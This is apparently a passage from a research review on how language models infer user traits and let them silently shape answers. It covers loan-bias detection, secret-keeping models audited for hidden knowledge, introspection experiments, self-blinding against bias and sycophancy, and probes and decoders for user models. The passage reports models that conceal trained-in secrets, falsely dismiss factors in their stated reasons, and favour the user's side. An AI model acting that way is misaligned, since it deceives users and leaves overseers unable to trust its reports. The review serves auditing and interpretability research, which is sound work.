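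The definition also counts a dismissal as a citation. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background affects the decision anyway, this remark is a false denial, which is worse than silence. The procedure still removes the factor because the model mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues list such removals among the method's limitations. The method can also miss an indirect report, where the model cites a trait or hobby that stands in for the factor.

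To test the whole procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or while hiding the reason. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for citations of the bias.

### Models that researchers trained to keep a secret

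Researchers don't usually know what a model knows, so they can't tell whether a test of awareness has missed something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing the knowledge and training it into the models. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions with answers that fitted a user of one gender. For example, when a user asked how much iron they needed, the answer gave the recommended amount for women, even though the user hadn't mentioned gender. Other examples taught the model to refuse when a user asked directly, "What is my gender?"

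The model learned the secret, since it did far better than chance on two-option questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. It did about as well as an untrained model given the gender in its prompt. The model refuses to state the user's gender but correctly chooses "two X chromosomes", which requires almost the same knowledge, so it would fail one awareness test and pass another.

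Other versions of Gemma learned a secret word, such as "gold", that they could hint at but not say. For each version, a small language model acted as an auditor. It saw one response, sometimes with extra evidence, and guessed the secret. A random guess would be right half the time for gender and almost never for the word.

| What the auditor saw | Correct about gender | Correct about the word |
|---|---|---|
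| An ordinary answer or hint | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| The same, with the best reading of the model's internal state | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| A reply to a direct question about the secret | 50.5% | 1.1% |
| The same, with the best reading of the internal state | 87.0% | 4.1% |
| The result of the best method using text alone | 97.7% | 7.2% |

The best text-only methods got the model to continue a text instead of answering a question. Their success depended heavily on wording. In a preliminary test, ten wordings of one such method identified the user's gender with accuracy ranging from 45% to 88%, so a researcher who happened to choose a poor one would have concluded that the model lacked this knowledge.

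No method revealed the secret word reliably when the auditor started from a direct question. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse to say the word without using it internally, in which case reading the model's internals would reveal little. The text-only methods did poorly because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and they did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. A test that works well for one piece of knowledge may therefore fail for another.

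A simpler explanation for the low score on ordinary answers is that the researchers deliberately chose requests where gender rarely matters, such as how to sit properly at a desk. A stronger auditor, or one that saw many answers from the same model, might also have done better. These models were also trained on explicit examples of refusals. A chatbot that never mentions why it chose a film has usually had no such training, so it may be much easier to question.

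### Is an explanation given afterwards a report?

Suppose the user asks the model whether it took them for a teenager, and it replies that the curfew gave that impression. The curfew is still in the context, so the model may be working out the user's age for the first time, as anyone reading the chat could. The reply therefore doesn't show that the model considered the user's age when it chose the films.

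Researchers could check this by replacing the film list with the one from the neutral chat, which includes the courtroom drama, and asking again. If the model still replies that it took the user for a teenager, its reply isn't evidence of what shaped the original list. A denial is just as hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the link between the curfew and the films isn't obvious from the text.

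*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison to define introspection: a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a looser definition that doesn't require direct access, so a model's correct inference from its own text could qualify. The stricter definition is more useful for detecting silent influence, because outsiders can draw inferences from the text without asking the model.

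In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic tried to meet a strict standard for a model's self-reports. A report had to be accurate, and it had to change if the internal state changed. The model could not have inferred its state by reading its own output, and it had to recognize the state before putting it into words. The experiments provide only indirect evidence that this last requirement was met.

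The researchers recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing bread. They told the model that they might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It noticed before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection. A model that is casually asked about a film list gets no such explanation either.

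Another experiment comes closer to the film example. The model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but the researchers filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. If they also added the activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The text was the same each time, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier internal state, not just on rereading the text to work out what it would have said. But it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so a model can draw on a real trace of what happened and still explain it falsely.

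Later experiments found similar abilities and weaknesses in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into a model from the Qwen family. The model normally denied noticing anything, but after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial under one prompt therefore doesn't show that a model can't report the knowledge.

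Training can also help models detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which, after light training, models detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain what had influenced an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. On new questions, the copy got both right 83.4% of the time. Without training, Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in just 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for a change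 in about half.

A Llama model that received the same training predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1% of the time. Llama did better than Qwen at the related task of describing what Llama's own activations represent, so Qwen was not simply the better learner. Each model therefore seems to have some access to its own workings that the other lacks. But the trained copy predicts what a hint would do, which is not quite the same as remembering what shaped a particular answer. Li and colleagues suggest that similar training could teach models to describe the traits they infer about users.

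### Putting report and influence on one scale

Even with a good question, a researcher must compare what the model reports with what its answers reveal. Suppose half of the chats contain "my mum wants me home by ten" and the other half "my landlord wants quiet by ten". A reader guesses which line was in the chat, first from the model's film list alone, then from its reply to a question about the user's age or from its chain of thought. Each task gives a percentage of correct guesses, which converts to d′, the measure of sensitivity that psychologists use for direct and indirect tests. If the reader guesses better from the film lists, the model's behaviour reveals more about the line than its report does.

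For a fair comparison, the reader must guess from one response at a time, as with the babies' weights. The question that prompts the report should also ask for the same distinction the reader has to make.

The secret-keeping models provide such a comparison. The auditor identified the user's gender from 50.5% of replies to direct questions (d′ = 0.02) and 51.8% of everyday answers (d′ = 0.09). Both percentages have a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the model shows no dissociation on everyday questions, even though it has knowledge of the gender. If the researchers had used the question about chromosomes as the indirect measure, the same model would have shown a large dissociation.

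A reader's tendency to prefer one guess can distort the percentages. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read the reasoning of a Gemma model, cut off before it revealed its decision, and predicted whether it would recommend honesty or deception. Gemini was right about 97% of the reasoning that led to honesty and 53% of the reasoning that led to deception. The paper describes the result for deception as chance. But a reader that predicts honesty for 97% of one group and only 47% of the other can tell the groups apart quite well. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a proportion p below it:

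d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.47) = 1.88 + 0.08 = 1.96

An unbiased reader with the same d′ would be right 84% of the time. The reasoning therefore contained plenty of information about the decision, but Gemini was biased towards predicting honesty.

When there are more than two possible cues, researchers can measure how many bits of information a model's report carries about the cue. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts, so a perfect report would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model's guesses carried 0.61 bits under one prompt and 1.05 under another.

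The same approach gives a different view of Claude's loan decisions. A reader who sees only the decision can guess that an approved applicant belongs to the minority and a rejected one doesn't. The accuracy of this guess is 50% plus half the shift in approval rates. If a citation always reveals the right answer, a reader who sees the reasoning is right whenever Claude cites the factor and half the time otherwise. The figures below assume this, and also that Claude cites the factor as often in ordinary cases as in flipped ones.

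| Factor | Correct from the decision | Correct from the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 51.9% | 56.2% |
| Ethnicity | 53.0% | 50.9% |

On these assumptions, Claude's decisions reveal more about ethnicity than its stated reasons do, but the opposite is true of religion. Religion passes the 30% threshold only because its citation rate of 12.4% is low compared with a perfect report. That rate is not low compared with an effect of 3.7 percentage points.

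Claude may still let religion sway its decision silently in some responses while mentioning it in others. To check, researchers could discard every response that cites religion and test whether the effect remains in the rest. They would need a better detector than GPT-5-mini, because any response whose citation the detector missed would be wrongly counted as silent.

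## Can a model leave the knowledge out when it is told to?

A teenager who wants the film recommendations an adult would get could add "ignore my age" to the request. This exclusion instruction provides a test that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. If the chat about homework and curfews still produces more high-school comedies than the neutral chat, the model has apparently used the user's age despite the instruction. Debner and Jacoby's students did something similar when they completed "sca–" with a word they were trying to avoid.

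Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used 65 scenarios that each end in a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always favouring the person. Each scenario had eight versions, for men and women described as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, making 520 prompts. Another version left out race and gender and called the person "they", to serve as the blinded baseline.

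The scenarios came from an older dataset in which a language model had written the versions of each scenario. The wording varied with the person described. For example, one scenario called a 60-year-old Hispanic woman "young" and a white man of the same age "old". Christian and Mazor found this and replaced the texts with templates, so that their versions differed only in race, gender and the accompanying grammar.

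They measured each model's preference for "yes" in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and 2.2 means a 90% chance of "yes". They then averaged how far the responses were from the blinded one, in either direction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
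| Ignore all race and gender information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version of the scenario without race and gender | 3.81 | 7.25 |

In the last condition, the model was supposed to rewrite the scenario itself, but the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had written it. Even with the blinded text in its context, each model's answers were further from the ones it gave when blinded than they were with no instruction.

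These distances don't show how many decisions would change. A shift of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds by 47, but if a model starts at 6 logits, the chance of "yes" rises only from 99.8% to nearly 100%.

### How answers can become fairer but less blind

The first three instructions reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women. The fourth, which used a rewritten scenario, left no significant group differences. But all four moved the answers further from the blinded ones.

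This is possible because an instruction can shift the answers for every group together. Suppose a model's blinded response to a loan application is 0.5 logits, and when it sees the applicant's gender, with no instruction, it gives women 1.5 and men 0.5. The gap between the groups is 1, and the average distance from the blinded response is 0.5. If an instruction raises both groups to 4, the gap disappears but the distance grows to 3.5. The model now treats men and women alike, but it readily approves a loan it would have hesitated over without knowing the applicant's gender. Qwen's answers shifted this way. Seeing race and gender made it more inclined to say "yes" overall, and the first three instructions strengthened that tendency.

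Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen shifted the other way, from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19, when told not to discriminate.

### Asking a blinded copy

A model, unlike a person, can query a copy of itself that hasn't been shown the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the model and returned its reply. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. Both almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

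Many of the prompts the models sent were poorly blinded. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its prompts, and Qwen left them in 78%. The researchers therefore did the redaction themselves, showed each model a "yes" or "no" from its blinded copy, and measured whether the model gave the same answer.

Both models usually did. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than they were with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. This suggests that the models had failed earlier because they couldn't work out what they would have said without the information. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, a 2026 study, describes a similar weakness, in which removing certain words changes what a model writes even though the model judges that it would not. But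 the models in the self-blinding experiment mostly followed the copy whether it said "yes" or "no", so they may simply have trusted the tool.

People can imitate ignorance fairly well. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and had them play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players, and other people couldn't tell them apart. A model's answer might also look as if the model lacked the knowledge, so researchers need to compare it with the blinded copy's answer.

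### Taking the user's side

Christian and Mazor also tested whether models could ignore which side of a dispute the user was on. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after cooking. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

Switching the labels changed support for the same position by 16.1 logits for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction to avoid this bias. GPT-4.1 improved somewhat under most of them, but "Do not be sycophantic" made it favour the other party by 5.9 logits.

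The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that saw the parties only under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The paper gives 94% and 89% for Qwen, although these don't fit the overall figure of 85% it gives for that model. The bias towards the user became much smaller but remained significant.

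The evidence doesn't establish Christian and Mazor's conclusion that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. They base it on the models overriding an impartial verdict that was in the context. But the "my side" label was also still there, and if the models couldn't stop it from influencing them, they would also reject more verdicts against the user. The models answered in one word, without giving reasons that could help decide between these explanations.

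### Why exclusion fails

Models also fail to exclude information in other settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models grading answers shifted their scores towards earlier ones despite being told to disregard them. It also cites a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the failure isn't universal.

One possible cause is that the model can't stop the influence. By the time it reads "ignore my age", it has already processed the curfew, and *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) argues that avoiding an irrelevant source later doesn't remove what it has already contributed to the activations. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports a similar problem with corrections. Models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In a control, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner instead.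 In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" as the meeting day were 1.8 to 10 times higher when the meeting day had been corrected than in the control. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted away from "Thursday".

A model may also fail to apply the instruction to everything it covers. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers about 82.5% of the time when asked directly about something that had since changed, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when later events mattered indirectly. For example, a model with a supposed cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. A request for five films is also indirect, because it doesn't mention age.

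Models that reason before answering did better on the indirect questions. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 72% of the time, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The one-word answers in Christian and Mazor's study may therefore understate what reasoning models can do.

The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o restate its cutoff in a short sentence before answering. This raised its share of correct answers to indirect questions from 51% to 65%, so the model could have excluded the later knowledge in some of the cases where it had failed. Telling it to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, and the researchers suspect that this reasoning brought in the later events.

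Overcorrection is a third possibility. The model avoids the answer its knowledge would suggest but doesn't reach the one it would have given without that knowledge. When GPT-4o restated its cutoff, it moved away from its usual answer 77% of the time but reached the correct one only 65% of the time, so about one time in eight it moved to a different wrong answer. *SPAGBias* (2026) describes a town-planning example in which a model recommended a shopping mall for a mostly male community because men supposedly shop more than women. The recommendation went against the usual stereotype but still depended on gender.

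Training might make a model overcorrect even without an instruction. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest this as one reason all the gender and racial biases they found favoured women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for it. They propose testing this by comparing models before and after they are trained to avoid discrimination, or by checking whether the preference for women holds in stereotypically male jobs.

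Finally, naming a trait may draw attention to it. *Best laid plans* found this in people, whose automatic racial bias grew even when they were trying to avoid using race. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect by asking Llama 3.1 8B for descriptions and forbidding it to mention a concept, such as a white bear in an arctic scene. The model never used the forbidden words, but its descriptions were closer in meaning to the concept than those it wrote when the prompt didn't mention it. The difference was real but small, at 0.012 on the researchers' similarity scale.

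### A control for the instruction itself

To find out whether the instruction causes the shift, researchers can add it to the blinded input as well. In the film example, this requires four conditions. The table gives an invented share of lists with a high-school comedy for three of them:

| Chat | No instruction | "Ignore my age" |
|---|---|---|
| Homework and curfews | 50% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | To be measured |

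If the neutral chat with the instruction still gives 20%, the extra 10 percentage points after the curfew chat are an exclusion failure. If it gives 30%, mentioning age is enough to produce the extra comedies, and the curfew no longer has any effect. An instruction that names an unrelated trait, such as "ignore my height", would show whether any instruction to ignore a trait has the same effect.

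A model that overcorrects would include comedies less often after the curfew chat than after the neutral one, with the instruction given in both. To check whether the model misunderstood the instruction, researchers can reword it and test it on easy cases, as Debner and Jacoby did with words that students had seen clearly. If the model succeeds on easy cases but the curfew still affects its film lists under every wording, the most likely explanation is that the model can't stop the influence.

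Christian and Mazor seem to have compared all their conditions with blinded answers to the request without any added instruction, so some of the 9.24 logits for GPT-4.1 could come from the words "if you didn't know". The differences between groups don't have this problem, because all eight versions of a scenario carried the same instruction. The models' clearest failure to leave the knowledge out is therefore that both still favoured Black people under the first three instructions.

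### The process dissociation equations and the film list

Psychologists would add an inclusion condition, in which the user asks for films that suit the age the model has inferred. Suppose the lists then include a high-school comedy 70% of the time, compared with 30% under exclusion and 20% after the neutral chat. The equations that Jacoby derived for people give estimates of control (C) and automatic influence (A):

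C = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

A = 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

A is well above the neutral rate of 0.20, which suggests that the curfew makes comedies more likely whatever the user asks for. Now suppose the model overcorrects and avoids anything a teenager might like, so the exclusion rate falls to 5%:

C = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

A = 0.05 / (1 − 0.65) = 0.14

A is now below the neutral rate because the model is still using the user's age, but in the opposite direction. But a researcher would conclude from A that the curfew has little or no automatic influence. *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure* reports a related problem in people. They excluded words they had processed more deeply so well that the rates reached the floor, which partly explains why the estimates of automatic retrieval fell.

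The equations also give the wrong result for a model that obeys perfectly. Debner and Jacoby's students had to avoid a particular word, so a student with perfect control would never give it. A model told "Ignore my age" should instead produce the list it would have produced without knowing the user's age, which includes a comedy 20% of the time. But for that exclusion rate of 0.20, the equations give an A of 0.40, twice the neutral rate.

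This can be fixed by assuming that a model in control includes comedies at the neutral rate, g. The exclusion equation becomes:

E = Cg + A(1 − C)

The inclusion equation stays the same, I = C + A(1 − C). Solving the two gives:

C = (I − E) / (1 − g)

A = (E − Cg) / (1 − C)

| Exclusion rate | A, original equations | A, corrected equations | Difference from the neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
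| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.60 | −0.15 |

The corrected equations give the right answer for the obedient model. For the overcorrecting model they give a negative probability, which is impossible, so the model must be doing something the equations don't account for. Like the original equations, the corrected ones assume independence and invariance.

No published study appears to have given a language model both instructions and estimated C and A from the results. Ren and Wang (2026) come close in *Automatic or Controlled?*. They had 15 models classify words as living or non-living, and repeated each word after a gap. In models trained only to predict text, repetition helped equally at every gap, which they take as a sign of automatic processing. In most models also trained to follow instructions, the benefit shrank as the gap grew. But they didn't tell the models to use or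 ignore the earlier word, so the experiment can't show whether the models could have ignored it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, on cases the researchers had selected because they tended to cause failures. The prompts include an instruction to ignore all memories and another to use them actively, which is close to the pair the equations require. However, a judge model scores how badly the memories intrude, whereas the equations require the rate at which a model gives a particular answer, such as a high-school comedy.

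### What the blinded baseline can replace

When the knowledge is in the context, the blinded baseline often makes the equations unnecessary. An answer's difference from the baseline shows how much influence remains and in which direction, without assuming independence. Blinding can also remove the influence. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate the urgency of emergency patients, then switched each patient's gender and counted how often the rating changed. When they deleted names, ages and genders from the records, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's ratings that changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that changed when the same case was run twice.

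But the baseline doesn't show whether the model could have prevented the influence. A list with too many comedies looks the same whether the model couldn't ignore the user's age or didn't try. The inclusion condition helps because it shows how much the list changes when the model tries to use the age. The blinded version must also contain no other cues. Deleting the curfew from the film chat would still leave the homework as a cue to the user's age, much as GPT-4.1 removed the word "woman" from some of its prompts but left "she".

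Editing a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training. If a model learned about the pandemic, no copy of it exists without that knowledge, although an older model might serve as a rough substitute. Researchers can compare a model's outputs under different instructions, which requires assumptions, or try to remove the knowledge from the model's activations.

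## What does it show if a user's traits can be read from a model's internal state?

Researchers have to find knowledge in a model's activations before they can remove it. They usually train a probe to predict a property, such as the user's age, from the activations. Probes often succeed on chats in which the user never states the property, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information, and sometimes the probe has learned something other than the property.

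### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Chen and colleagues trained such probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, using its 5,120 activations for one token at one layer:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x values are the activations, the θ values are the weights, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any total s into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the θ values, so that chats labelled "adolescent", for example, get high probabilities and other chats get low ones.

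Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate chats instead. A typical instruction asked for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the chats and tested them on the rest. For age, they had 3,200 chats to train 5,120 weights. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always match its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only scores on the held-out chats are informative. The best of these ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

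### Why a high score can mislead

A good score on held-out data may still reflect memorization by the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In a control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn random labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Most words recur in the test sentences, so memorization works there too.

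A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels correctly and 71.2% of the random ones. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Because the network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its high score on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second.

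*Probing via Prompting* (2022), a later paper, disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make it easier to learn any label attached to that word, including a random one. One method described in the paper got 74% of random labels right, which made it look the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

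With user traits, a bigger concern is that the probe may learn something that tends to accompany the trait. High selectivity doesn't rule this out, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that activations encode the property. A probe for age could have high selectivity and still respond only to school-related topics, because those topics correlate with age but not with random labels.

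A better control tests whether a probe relies on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's chain of thought will help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The researchers shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes with the shuffled labels. On average, the real probes scored 0.28 higher than the controls for one model and 0.26 higher for another on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

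In the film example, researchers could shuffle users' ages among chats on the same topic. A probe that clearly outperforms this control must be able to tell teenagers from adults who discuss the same topic.

A probe may also be responding to a particular word in a message instead of to the user. In a talk, Viegas (2024), who worked on the probes for LLaMa2Chat, gave the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe predicts that this user is wealthy, but the word "Rolls-Royce" alone might be enough to produce that prediction. Testing the probe on a message from someone who parks other people's Rolls-Royces would help show whether it is.

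Even if a probe detects the trait, the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the activations and measured how much this harmed the model's word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing it harmed the predictions.

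### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues used their probes to build TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows what the probes detect about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Nineteen people tried it, and after six turns the dashboard correctly identified 78% of their ages, genders and education levels, well below the probes' scores on invented chats. Averaged over all turns, it was correct 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

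However, a probe may misidentify a user's trait and still accurately reflect what the model inferred. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the incorrect reading was consistent with the chatbot's behavior. Comparing a probe's output with the facts about users therefore can't fully test whether it detects the model's own inferences.

The dashboard also let people change the user model. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low.

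The researchers trained one set of probes to read the user model and another to control it. For the reading probes, they added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) after the chat and took the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message.

This difference matters for silent influence because the added sentence prompts the model to work out the user's age. A reading probe could therefore succeed even if the model had not represented age when it chose the films. Psychologists would call the reading probe a direct measure, even though it bypasses the model's answer. A control probe gives better evidence of what the model had inferred before anyone asked.

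To test whether the probes could control the model's answers, the researchers multiplied each probe's weights by a strength factor and added the result to the activations at ten layers, a technique called steering. They wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had the model answer each one twice, steered towards opposite values of the trait. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which value.

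| Measure | Probe | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out chats | Reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy on held-out chats | Control | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful interventions | Reading | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful interventions | Control | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, although the reading probes detected every trait more accurately. So the most accurate direction for detecting a trait is not always the best one for changing it. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later reported linear directions for user traits in several other open chatbots.

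### When stereotypes override what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues objected that the invented chats conveyed traits mostly through stereotypes, so nobody could separate the effect of a stereotype from that of a stated trait. They trained their own probes only on introductions, such as one in which a user gives their age as 16. They added a "no information" class for introductions that stated no trait, then applied the probes to their simulated chats.

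After chats with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral chats. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. But when the simulated user asked about their traits directly, none of the three models tested named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

This looks like a dissociation, but the models could refuse to answer, whereas the probe always had to pick a class. The probes also performed poorly on chats unlike their training data. After neutral chats they should have kept predicting "no information", but the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child". Another measure, which doesn't require a trained probe, gives some independent support. The researchers checked the probability the models assigned to words such as "Asian" after "I think the race of this user is", and stereotyped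 chats shifted these probabilities too.

The inferences sometimes persisted even when users had stated a different identity. For example, a user might introduce himself as a man and then discuss clothing design. Llama's probe assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time in such chats. For some combinations, such as white users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the group matching the stereotype in 56% to 74% of chats and the stated group in 24% to 39%.

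The models' answers changed less consistently. On indirect questions, only Gemma mentioned the stereotyped group more often across all combinations of one trait, gender, with increases of 8 to 26 percentage points.

Steering towards the stated identity largely counteracted the stereotypes. By the end of the chat, the stated group was the models' most likely description of the user in more than 77% of cases. But steering towards "no information" made some answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. Evidently, steering along a direction that helps a probe detect missing information doesn't remove information from the model.

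### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A linear probe can detect only the traits that researchers train it on. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, instead trained one language model to answer questions about another's activations. They gave it activations along with questions and correct answers, so it could learn to answer new questions in ordinary language.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization, trained decoders of this kind to reveal what a model infers about its user. One concern was that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears. The decoders identified the model's inferences better than direct questioning did, including in new contexts. They also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited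 the model's internal state, which is stronger evidence than a match with the user's actual traits.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made the decoder compress the activations into a short list of concepts before answering, so it is easier to see what an answer is based on.

Decoders can also give fluent answers that have nothing to do with the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critique of a related method, reports an experiment in which the decoder did as well or better when it received no activations. In another experiment, the decoder had to predict the number a model was about to give as the answer to a simple sum, and it kept giving the same numbers whatever the sum was. A decoder might also reconstruct the chat from the activations and then infer the user's traits itself. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on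 the activations by asking the same question with the activations missing or taken from another user's chat. It is harder to rule out that the decoder is making its own inference, because it still needs the right activations to do so.

### A vector for both reading and writing

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to find a representation of the user that works for both reading and control. They used three open models, about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts, and 13 traits, including gender, income and whether the user means harm. Their method doesn't need to know who the users really are, because it takes the model's own answers about them as the target:

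1. The model reads a chat and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the answers into a probability for each option.
2. A copy of the model, called the teacher, reads the chat alone. A trained matrix A compresses its 4,096 activations at one layer and the last token, h, into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
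3. Another copy, the student, sees only the question. A second trained matrix, B, adds the user vector to its activations: h′ = h + Bv.
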